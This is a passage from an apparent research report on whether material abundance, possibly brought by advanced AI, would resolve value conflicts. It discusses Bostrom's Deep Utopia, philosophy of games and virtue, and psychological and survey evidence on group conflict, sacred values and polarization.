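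People today rarely give much more to charity when they learn that it does more good than they thought. Forethought suggests that they may spend a fixed share of their money on such causes regardless of the results. Cooperation would make the shared good much cheaper, but people like this would not spend any more on it.

### Evidence from wealth and reflection

Researchers could test whether personal wants have a limit by following the same people as their fortunes grew from a million dollars to a hundred million, and recording how much they spent on comfort, on outdoing their rivals and on causes they believed in. If spending levelled off and the rest of the money lay idle or went to charity, that would support the view that there is a limit. Lottery winners and heirs would be a better sample than self-made billionaires, because people who always want more are more likely to become billionaires.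 Researchers could also put the income question to the same people at much higher incomes, and replace the imaginary incomes with real payments.

Reflection is harder to study. Researchers could ask groups of people with similar moral views to spend months examining those views with different AI advisers, and measure whether the groups moved apart. If reflection were like a random walk, people who reflected a hundred times as long would end up about ten times as far apart on average. If the differences stopped growing, or shrank, Forethought's picture of a hundred-mile walk would be less convincing. The researchers should also ask people whether they would act on their new conclusions, since otherwise their demands would not change.

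Such studies could cover only a small part of the range of wealth that matters. Nobody can yet buy a galaxy or a thousand copies of themselves, so even if today's richest people lost interest in having more, their descendants might find something new to want.

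## Goods that depend on scarcity, danger or need

People who grow very rich may find new things to want, and they may also lose goods they had when they were poorer. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked which virtues the gods could have. He thought it absurd to call them brave, since nothing threatens them, or generous, since they have nobody to give to. He concluded that contemplation was the only human activity left to them.

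Abundance would make people more like those gods. If bread is free, nobody has to choose between keeping a loaf and sharing it, but sharing it is no longer a way to be kind to a hungry neighbour. The conflict between self-interest and generosity ends because the occasion for generosity is gone, much as a fall in crime leaves fewer occasions for mercy.

### Virtues that need trouble

George Orwell used this argument in *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) against the novelist H. G. Wells, who had described futures in which machines do the work and people are still strong, brave and generous. Orwell doubted that physical courage could survive without physical danger, and thought that loyalty and generosity would be "not only irrelevant but probably unimaginable" in a world where nothing went wrong. Wells's people would presumably have to invent dangers to keep their courage in practice, which Orwell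 compared to a London stockbroker going to the office in chain mail. He expected Wells to answer that harder tasks always lie ahead, such as settling another planet, but he thought machines would make that planet safe too.

Orwell was thinking mainly of physical danger, and abundance would leave other kinds of trouble. A man whose brother has died would still need company, and admitting a serious mistake to a friend would still take courage. People in a safe world could be ready to act bravely without ever having to, like a lifeboat crew in a calm year. But Aristotle thought people become brave by doing brave things, so a crew that has never gone out may be less brave than it thinks.

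It would also be odd to value courage and regret the end of danger. A firefighter who hoped for fires so that he could be brave would be a bad firefighter. Brave and generous acts usually aim to end somebody's danger or want, so people who admire them have good reason to welcome a world with less of both. Still, something is lost, since most of us admire a man who carries a child out of a burning house in a way that we don't admire a sprinkler, even if the child is equally safe.

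### When nobody needs human effort

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, extends the problem to almost everything people do. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose because machines can do everything better. Very cheap goods and labour would not be enough to create this condition, since a woman would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn French. In a post-instrumental society, tiny robots might condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI might edit French into her brain. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of these other reasons for effort "deep redundancy".

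In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom says that practical needs hold a life together as an exoskeleton holds an insect's soft parts. He thinks the value most at risk is purpose, meaning something worthwhile that a person can achieve only by using her abilities over time. Many people are proud to earn a living or be useful to their families, and even redecorating a house gives them something to work towards. If they could get all these results just by asking, they might feel that their lives had no point.

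Bostrom is confident that pleasure would survive in a world of abundance, and thinks it might be the most important single thing in life there. People could also enjoy beauty and understand truths far better than they do now, set themselves goals for the sake of pursuing them, and keep some purposes that come from other people and from traditions. It is less clear whether their lives would be meaningful. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that they would fall short on the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which requires a meaningful life to produce something of value. On Bostrom's own theory, loving and appreciating what is good can be enough.

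Bostrom, who is hopeful about extreme abundance, also thinks that ending present suffering might be reason enough to want such a world. But he says that living in it might require people to give up some values or rethink them in a fairly fundamental way.

### Obstacles that people choose

One reply is that people can replace the difficulties they lose with ones they choose. The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defends the insect in Aesop's fable that played while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and Hurka starts from this definition in *Games and the Good*, where he and Tasioulas debate what makes games valuable. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts the rule against carrying it there because she wants to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because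 he cannot afford a machine is not playing, since he would use one if he could.

Suits thought that if people could have anything they wanted, games would be their main occupation. One of his characters builds houses by carpentry, though he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka doubts that games are the highest good, but he argues that difficult activities are good in themselves and offers a way to score them. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose a task has one final goal, two middle goals that serve it, and two small goals that serve each middle goal. The final goal scores seven, the middle goals three each, and the four small goals one each, for a total of 17, compared with seven for seven unrelated goals.

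By the same count, someone who asks a machine for a house scores three for achieving two goals, asking and getting the house. A carpenter who builds it through the seven steps scores 17, the same as a settler who had to build one or freeze. Hurka finds an extra good in the carpenter's choice, because she values the difficulty for its own sake, whereas the settler may only want a roof.

But the settler's work has a value that the carpenter's lacks. A 2019 New Statesman article on games points out that curing a disease is good both for its result and because it is hard, while success in a game is good only because it is hard. In a rich world, machines would cure diseases and people would play difficult games, so both kinds of value would still exist, but no patient would live because of a person's hard work.

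Chosen difficulty can replace the challenge of a doctor's work but not her usefulness to patients. Suppose she spends ten years finding a cure and then learns that a machine found the same one that morning. Her work was just as hard, and her patients will recover just as well. She would probably still be disappointed, and not only about the lost fame, because she wanted to be the one who helped them. Yet we would think less of her if she wished the machine had failed so that the patients had to wait for her.

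Orwell doubted that chosen difficulty could replace even the challenge of necessary difficulty, because he thought people feel obliged to use a machine once it exists. He lived forty miles from London and would not spend two days walking there with a mule while buses passed him every ten minutes. This was a poor prediction about hobbies. People still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions run long distances beside roads full of cars.

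Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* raises a better objection about sport. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much she would be able to lift in two years' time. A contest would then come down to who followed the plan most faithfully, and somebody might lose because she missed a session to attend her mother's funeral. The weights would be just as hard to lift, but the contest would lose much of its excitement. Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. If so, predictable results would do less damage to sport, because two friends can enjoy a match even when both know who will win.

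### Purposes that come from other people

Bostrom argues that people can still be useful because they can need each other's own efforts. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants Ann herself to do something. No machine can do it for her, so she has a real purpose. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey". In Astral Codex Ten's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. This is worse because, although the climb relieves real sadness, the first person created that sadness to give the climber something to do.

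Ordinary cases are more convincing because they start from a wish someone already has. Bostrom's interviewer mentions a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. The Independent reports Bostrom's example of a gift made by hand to express a feeling for somebody. A grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and a robot lighting candles at her grave would not fulfil that wish. These purposes are in one way more personal than a doctor's, since a sick person would accept a cure from anyone.

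Goods that depend on a wish for human company are also less secure, because that wish may weaken as machines improve, whereas a sick man needs a cure whatever his tastes are. The interviewer said that a friend still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, and he wondered whether she would feel the same a year later.

### Quieter values

Bostrom also suggests that abundance might let people notice values they now overlook. He compares them to stars, which the sun's brightness hides during the day. Ending starvation and torture comes first, but once nobody suffers them, it would make sense to give more weight to subtler things, such as honouring one's ancestors, keeping up a tradition, or giving one's life a beautiful shape.

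This is a good argument about how people should spend their time. A man who tends the family graves while his neighbours go hungry has his priorities wrong, but he does nothing wrong if the neighbours are well fed. The argument doesn't show that tending graves would make up for the lost chance to feed somebody. Hammerton makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's whole book. Bostrom suggests that the pleasures and experiences of his utopia may compensate for a loss of meaning, but he does not defend a way of weighing one against the other. If the two goods are incommensurable, nobody may be able to show that the exchange is fair.

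*Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects that Bostrom's book is about how people much like him would want to live. The book contains little about honour, conquering enemies, or having as many descendants as there are stars. Conquest requires somebody to lose, and most readers will be happy to live without it. But pluralists cannot dismiss the warrior's values as mere tastes, because his courage and loyalty were real goods, even if peace is worth more.

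### Relieving need or keeping what it made possible

Abundance creates a choice between ending all need and keeping the goods that depend on it. Nobody faces this choice in a poor world, because somebody is still in need however much people give. The conflict is conceptual by the test used throughout this report, because no amount of resources can provide both a world without need and the chance to relieve it.

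Individual cases seem easy to decide. Bostrom says that our world would simply be better without childhood leukaemia, and hardly anyone would leave a child untreated so that her parents could show their devotion. Bayesian Investor's blog review *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and deciding that its top priority is to preserve the local ecosystem, including the psychopaths among its predators. He was attacking people who want to preserve wild nature as it is, but the example applies equally to anyone who would preserve human misery for the virtues it brings out.

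The difficulty is the combined effect of meeting many needs. Bostrom compares utopias to plastic surgery, in which removing a wart improves a face but a long series of improvements can ruin it. An AI might be right to relieve each need as it arose, and people could still end up with a world they liked less than they expected. Since no single decision would have been the mistake, refusing to help a particular person would be a cruel way to prevent that result.

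Parenthood shows how the conflict might reach ordinary families. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* considers a child who would be better off with an AI nanny than with her own parents. A father who insisted on raising her himself would keep his purpose but leave her worse off. The conflict would be much smaller if she wanted her father in particular, because the nanny could not give her his care, but a baby cannot say what she would prefer.

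### Living with less on purpose

Since communities can live differently, some could give up part of their abundance. The Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's book discusses his few brief remarks about zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who thinks climbing Everest is meaningless without a risk of death could go where no machine will rescue her. The review raises the question of what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind.

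Suppose a thousand people climb in a no-rescue zone each year, ten have fatal falls, and nine of those call for help before they die. If rescuers answer, the zone is no more dangerous than anywhere else for a climber who can still call. If rescuers don't answer, they let nine people die whom they could easily have saved. The climbers could agree beforehand that nobody will come, but rescuers would still have to refuse a frightened climber who had changed her mind.

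Whether hardship keeps its value when people can end it depends on what they value in it. Amartya Sen contrasted a person who fasts with one who starves. Both may eat equally little, but the person fasting could choose to eat. For that person, the choice is part of the fast's value, because giving up food means little when there is none. The same is true of a nun's poverty or a hermit's silence, and abundance may make these goods greater, since there is more to renounce.

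Other goods disappear once people can be rescued or leave. A climber who can summon a rescuer needs stamina but much less courage. Neighbours who depend on each other in a bad winter no longer share a fate if any of them can leave for a warm city in the morning. Astral Codex Ten asks whether a deep utopia would have its own Amish, who do heavy farm work knowing that they will go hungry if the corn fails. They could be sure of that only if the rich people next door had promised not to help. A hungry village would also give those rich people a chance to be generous, which they had lost, but helping would end the hardship that the village had chosen.

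Adults might reasonably accept such a promise for themselves, but their children could not. A community that let its children have medicine and food from outside would lose much of the danger it wanted to keep. It could still do without machines for building barns or ploughing fields, so that people had to help one another with the work. That would preserve much neighbourly kindness, but not the kind that involves saving a life.

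Astral Codex Ten's most extreme suggestion is a simulation in which a person lives as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of his earlier life. He could not end the hardship whenever he liked, because he would not know that he had chosen it. But if the soldiers around him had no feelings, his courage and generosity would help nobody. If they had feelings, the designers would have created people who suffered and died in his wars so that he could have a more interesting life.

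## What greater wealth has done to value conflicts so far

No society has yet been rich enough to test directly whether abundance would end value conflicts. The indirect evidence comes from countries that are far richer than they were a century ago, and from experiments in which psychologists staged small conflicts and controlled what each side could gain. This evidence often mixes two effects. Wealth may reduce fights over material shares, such as wages, land and taxes, and it may also change how much people disagree about how to live. For example, a country could easily have fewer strikes than before but more disputes about abortion.

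### Boys competing for prizes

The Robbers Cave experiment is the usual evidence that scarcity causes conflict. In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp in an Oklahoma state park. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes how the staff let two groups form and then tried to make them hostile to each other. The main contest was a tournament of games, with prizes for the winning group and none for the losers, though Big Think presents the clash as a fight over food. The boys were soon raiding each other's cabins and burning flags.

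Sherif chose boys of similar age, religion and family background who did not disagree about how to live. The experiment suggests that competing for prizes can turn people with similar values against each other, but it cannot show whether people with different values would get on if there were prizes for everyone. Sherif also never tried giving both groups what they wanted. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, arranged meetings between the groups did little to reduce the tension, so the staff set problems that neither group could solve alone, beginning with a failure of the camp's water supply. The boys made peace partly because they had to deal with a shortage together.

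Later research has weakened even the modest conclusion. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, interviewed former campers and staff and found that the adults had done much to cause the trouble. They supplied the matches for the flag burning and ignored bullying. Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey had picked athletic boys, expecting them to be more competitive. He also told Perry that the staff let the Eagles win because some of the boys on that team were homesick and might have left if they had lost.

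Sherif had run a similar camp in New York State in 1953. The boys there made friends before the staff divided them, and when one team won a game, it congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship. Some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping its owners would blame the other group. The boys became angry with the staff instead, and one boy found a notebook of observations. Sherif wrote the camp off as a failure. According to Australian Book Review's discussion of Perry's later book on the subject, Sherif stopped the study early and then suppressed it.

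Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018) fairly points out that manipulation by the staff doesn't prove Sherif's theory wrong. Many real conflicts over land and water support it. But Sherif's two camps together suggest that competition for prizes doesn't reliably make enemies, and that hostility is more likely when somebody in charge wants a fight. Rich societies will have such people too, even if ending shortages removes one of their best pretexts.

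### Favouring one's own group for nothing

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), he and three colleagues told schoolboys aged 14 and 15 that their groups reflected whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups.

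One of the questions offered 13 pairs of payments, in units of a tenth of a penny. Every third pair looked like this:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a boy in one's own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| To a boy in the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Total paid out | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own group would choose the last pair, which also pays the most overall. Instead, the boys tended to give up some of their own group's money to keep the other group from getting further ahead. They also cared about fairness, so few chose the first pair.

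This is good evidence that groups can be rivals without scarcity, because the boys turned down a choice that would have given both groups more. Wealth does little to satisfy a wish to be ahead, as the surveys on relative income also suggested, and the boys wanted this for groups that had existed for only a few minutes.

The effect is mild, though. The boys favoured their own group when handing out tiny sums, and none of them attacked the other group. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi later found that much of the favouritism disappeared when people knew that members of their own group could not reward them for it. So Tajfel's boys may have been partly hoping for favours in return, which would make their motive more material than it looks. The German psychologist Amélie Mummendey found that people mostly stopped favouring their own group when they had to hand out something unpleasant,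 such as bursts of noise, instead of money. A much richer world would probably still have group loyalties, but the experiments don't show that these would lead to violence.

Like the boys at Robbers Cave, Tajfel's boys had no serious disagreement about values, only a supposed difference in whether they liked Klee's paintings. Both experiments are about conflicts over who gets more, so evidence on conflicts over how people should live has to come from elsewhere.

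### Growth and tolerance

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman makes the most optimistic historical argument in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. When nearly everyone is living better than before, people feel less need to be ahead of their neighbours and become more willing to extend opportunities to minorities and immigrants. When incomes stagnate, they can feel they are doing well only by being ahead of their neighbours, so they defend their position.

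Friedman supported this with evidence from long periods of American history. The civil rights laws of the 1960s came during fast and widely shared growth, while racial segregation hardened in the South during the hard times of the late nineteenth century. He admitted a large exception: the Great Depression of the 1930s led to the New Deal rather than a general turn to intolerance. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on a handful of periods in one country, and wars and changes in political leadership occurred at the same time.

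Friedman's argument is also about rising incomes rather than high ones. Suppose incomes double every 25 years for a century and then stop rising. People would be 16 times richer than their great-grandparents but no better off than their parents, and on Friedman's account they might become less tolerant. No economy could sustain the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario for long, because in a century it would multiply output about 15 million times. If Friedman is right, people might be unusually generous while abundance is arriving, but might not stay that way once incomes level off.

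Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, tested a related idea with far more data. Between 2020 and 2023, they surveyed about 20,400 US residents to measure zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains tend to be another's losses. Each person got a score from 0 to 1 based on how far they agreed with four statements, such as that when one income class becomes wealthier, it is usually at the expense of others. People also ranked their family's income against other families', now and when they were growing up, and did the same for their parents and grandparents. Those whose families had moved up the ranks scored lower on zero-sum thinking.

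That finding concerns rank, so it can't simply be applied to a world in which everyone gets richer. If every income rose a hundredfold, no family would move up in rank. Chinoy and colleagues' international data are more useful. They compared zero-sum thinking among about 91,000 people in the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes in many countries, with how fast the country's economy had grown during each person's first 20 years. People who had grown up with more growth were less zero-sum, after allowing for their age.

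The estimated difference is small, though. Someone who grew up with growth of 5 percent a year would score about 0.02 lower, on the scale from 0 to 1, than someone who grew up with none. Extending the same line to 18 percent growth gives a drop of about 0.07. That extrapolation is very long and might be badly wrong in either direction, but nothing in the data suggests that fast growth would make zero-sum thinking disappear.

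Zero-sum beliefs can also last for generations. Black Americans whose ancestors had been enslaved scored higher on zero-sum thinking than other Black Americans, and people scored higher if their grandparents had grown up in a county with more slavery. Chinoy and colleagues note that such thinking may persist where life is no longer zero-sum. The first few generations to live with abundance could keep fighting over shares out of habit.

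Less zero-sum thinking would only partly help the case for abundance. In the American survey, people who thought in less zero-sum terms were more open to immigration but less supportive of redistributive taxes and programmes. Growth might therefore make people friendlier to outsiders but less willing to share wealth with them, and sharing would still be necessary however rich a society became.

All four statements in the survey concern economic gains. Someone may be sure that a neighbour's wealth costs them nothing and still want the law to forbid that neighbour's marriage.

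### Money for sacred land

Some conflicts over material things are also conflicts over values, and researchers have tested whether money can settle them. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They asked about peace deals that would require giving up something important, such as land, sovereignty over East Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return to their former homes.

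Everyone in the experiments opposed such compromises, but some ruled them out no matter how much their people would gain. For them, the issue was what Ginges and colleagues call a sacred value. Among the settlers, 46 percent thought Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel, whatever the benefit. Among the students, 54 percent held the equivalent view about both Jerusalem and the right of return.

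Ginges and colleagues then gave each person one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment the settlers read the following:

- In the basic deal, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, would not have to take in any refugees, and would live beside a Palestinian state.
- In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- In the third version, there was no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

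Adding money to the deal reduced objections among people who merely had a strong preference about the issue, as an economist would expect. Among those who held the issue sacred, it increased anger at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. This happened among both Israelis and Palestinians.

The concession by the other side worked better, even though it made no practical difference to the deal, since Israel would not have had to take in refugees anyway. Among settlers who held the land sacred, the odds of strongly supporting violence fell to about a quarter of their level under the basic deal. Among Palestinian refugees, a similar concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of saying they would feel joy at a suicide attack. In interviews, a Hamas spokesman and a retired Israeli general each asked for something that would require no land or money. The spokesman wanted an Israeli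 apology for 1948 before any negotiation over the right of return, and the general wanted recognition of Israel as a Jewish state.

Defenders of abundance can object that the offers were small. Israel had about seven million people in 2007, so $1 billion a year came to about $140 per person annually. Perhaps people who refuse that would accept a fortune. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, had led some psychologists to conclude that people do abandon supposedly sacred values when the price is high enough. But another of the settlers' deals, the closest the experiments came to abundance, offered a life of "peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism", and it also backfired.

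A better objection is that abundance need not come as an offer to trade. The settlers were angry because somebody seemed to be putting a price on holy land. If everyone became rich without giving anything up, they would have no bribe to resent, and people with comfortable lives might slowly come to care less about the land. These experiments can't rule that out, but they do count against the hope that people could settle such disputes with money if they were rich enough, which some kinds of moral trade would require.

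The choices were all hypothetical and concerned one exceptionally bitter conflict. In a summary on Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran, one of the researchers, writes that material offers also backfired in work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Israel and Palestine, though it comes from the same group of researchers. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he writes that the effect appears even for issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. If people can come to regard a nuclear programme as sacred within a generation, a rich society could produce new sacred disputes as the old ones fade.

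### What people want in richer countries

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that wealth changes what people argue about. In the surveys behind *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he asked Western Europeans to choose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose a greater say and free speech postmaterialists. Older people, who had grown up with war and depression, were much more likely to be materialists than people who grew up in the prosperous years after 1945.

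Inglehart explained this by arguing that people care most about what is scarce and tend to keep the priorities they form when young. A generation that has always had enough food takes it for granted and worries about other things. He also thought class struggles over income would give way to disputes about abortion, the environment and the roles of men and women. His evidence supports half of the scarcity claim, in that security does make people care less about material shares, but they may argue more about how to live instead.

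The World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped to found, shows a similar shift across countries. According to Forethought's summary, industrial societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values. Richer, knowledge-based societies then tend to move from "survival" values, which put security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, participation and personal choice. If every country changed in this way, wealth might eventually bring general agreement that people should live as they like.

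Forethought gives several reasons why the movement might not continue after very advanced AI. It may owe a lot to which countries happened to become powerful, and might have gone differently if China had industrialised first. Liberal societies may also have done well because a modern economy needs educated people who think for themselves. If machines did the thinking, a government could keep its citizens obedient without making the country poorer.

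Countries did not generally come to agree on values as wealth grew between 1981 and 2022. Across the 76 countries that the survey covered at least twice in that period, national averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values asked in every round. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality can be justified grew by 141 percent, and the spread on euthanasia by 61 percent. The countries that moved furthest from the rest were mostly rich Western ones. Neighbouring countries became more alike, however, and the overall divergence slowed in the later rounds.

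Between 2000 and 2020, output per person doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. People's average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between the two places widened from 0.20 to 0.30.

A gap of this kind might close again. If both places kept moving at the same speeds, Canada would reach the top of the scale in about 20 years and Hong Kong in about 75. Other gaps have no such natural end, because countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent over the period of the surveys, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 percent. (Pakistan is still much poorer than Australia, so this pair says less about wealth than Canada and Hong Kong do.)

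Countries can diverge without coming into conflict, as Canada and Hong Kong can over homosexuality, and a defender of separate places could see this as evidence that separation works. But countries diverged most on how much freedom individuals should have to go against their families and communities, including on divorce, abortion and the obedience of children. Outsiders are also most tempted to intervene on these questions.

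People may also become more tolerant without agreeing. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules about what is proper in a given situation. These norms have loosened over time, though some societies are still stricter than others. Looser rules about daily behaviour give people less to quarrel about, even if they still disagree about what a good life is.

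### Disagreement inside rich countries

An AI that set values for a whole country would have to deal with disagreements among its citizens, and those disagreements have also changed with development. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used answers from 364,142 people in 105 countries between 1999 and 2022. They used a computer program to split each national sample into two groups, making opinions as similar as possible within each group and as different as possible between them. They then measured how far apart the groups were, how much opinions varied within each group, and how equal the groups were in size.

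The groups differed far more on cultural questions, such as whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified, than on incomes, competition or state ownership. Less developed countries usually had a large conservative group and a small liberal one. In more developed countries, both groups were more liberal and closer to equal in size, and in the most developed countries the liberal group was usually larger.

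Young and colleagues measured development by the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Their average score for how equal the two opinion groups are in size corresponds roughly to a 70–30 split. A country one standard deviation higher on the index would be expected to split about 57–43. The groups' opinions would be no further apart, and perhaps slightly closer, but neither group could easily outvote the other. A policy that offended the smaller group would also offend many more people.

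This comparison covers a wide range of wealth. The richest countries today have average incomes more than 50 times those of the poorest, after adjusting for prices. Bostrom and colleagues estimated that the world economy would have to grow by about that much to guarantee everyone a comfortable income. Countries differ in much besides wealth, and the data show only that development and evenly split opinions are correlated. Still, given this pattern, it would be surprising if another fiftyfold rise in income made people agree about abortion.

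Young and colleagues also found no reliable link between a country's growth over the previous five years and any of their three measures. This doesn't refute Friedman, who was writing about longer periods and about tolerance more than agreement, but it gives little support to the idea that a boom would bring people's opinions closer together.

In the United States, the gap between the two groups stayed about the same from 1988 to 2008, then widened on all 14 issues studied by 2020. Output per person was well over 50% higher in 2024 than in 1988, and the country grew richer during both periods, so greater wealth alone can't explain why the gap held steady and then widened.

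Research on inequality most clearly separates disputes over who gets what from disputes over how to live. Young and colleagues report that Gu and Wang, also using the World Values Survey, found that people in countries with more unequal wealth disagreed more about economic issues but not about cultural ones. If that link is causal, spreading wealth more evenly would reduce disputes about taxes and state ownership but do little about disputes over abortion or divorce.
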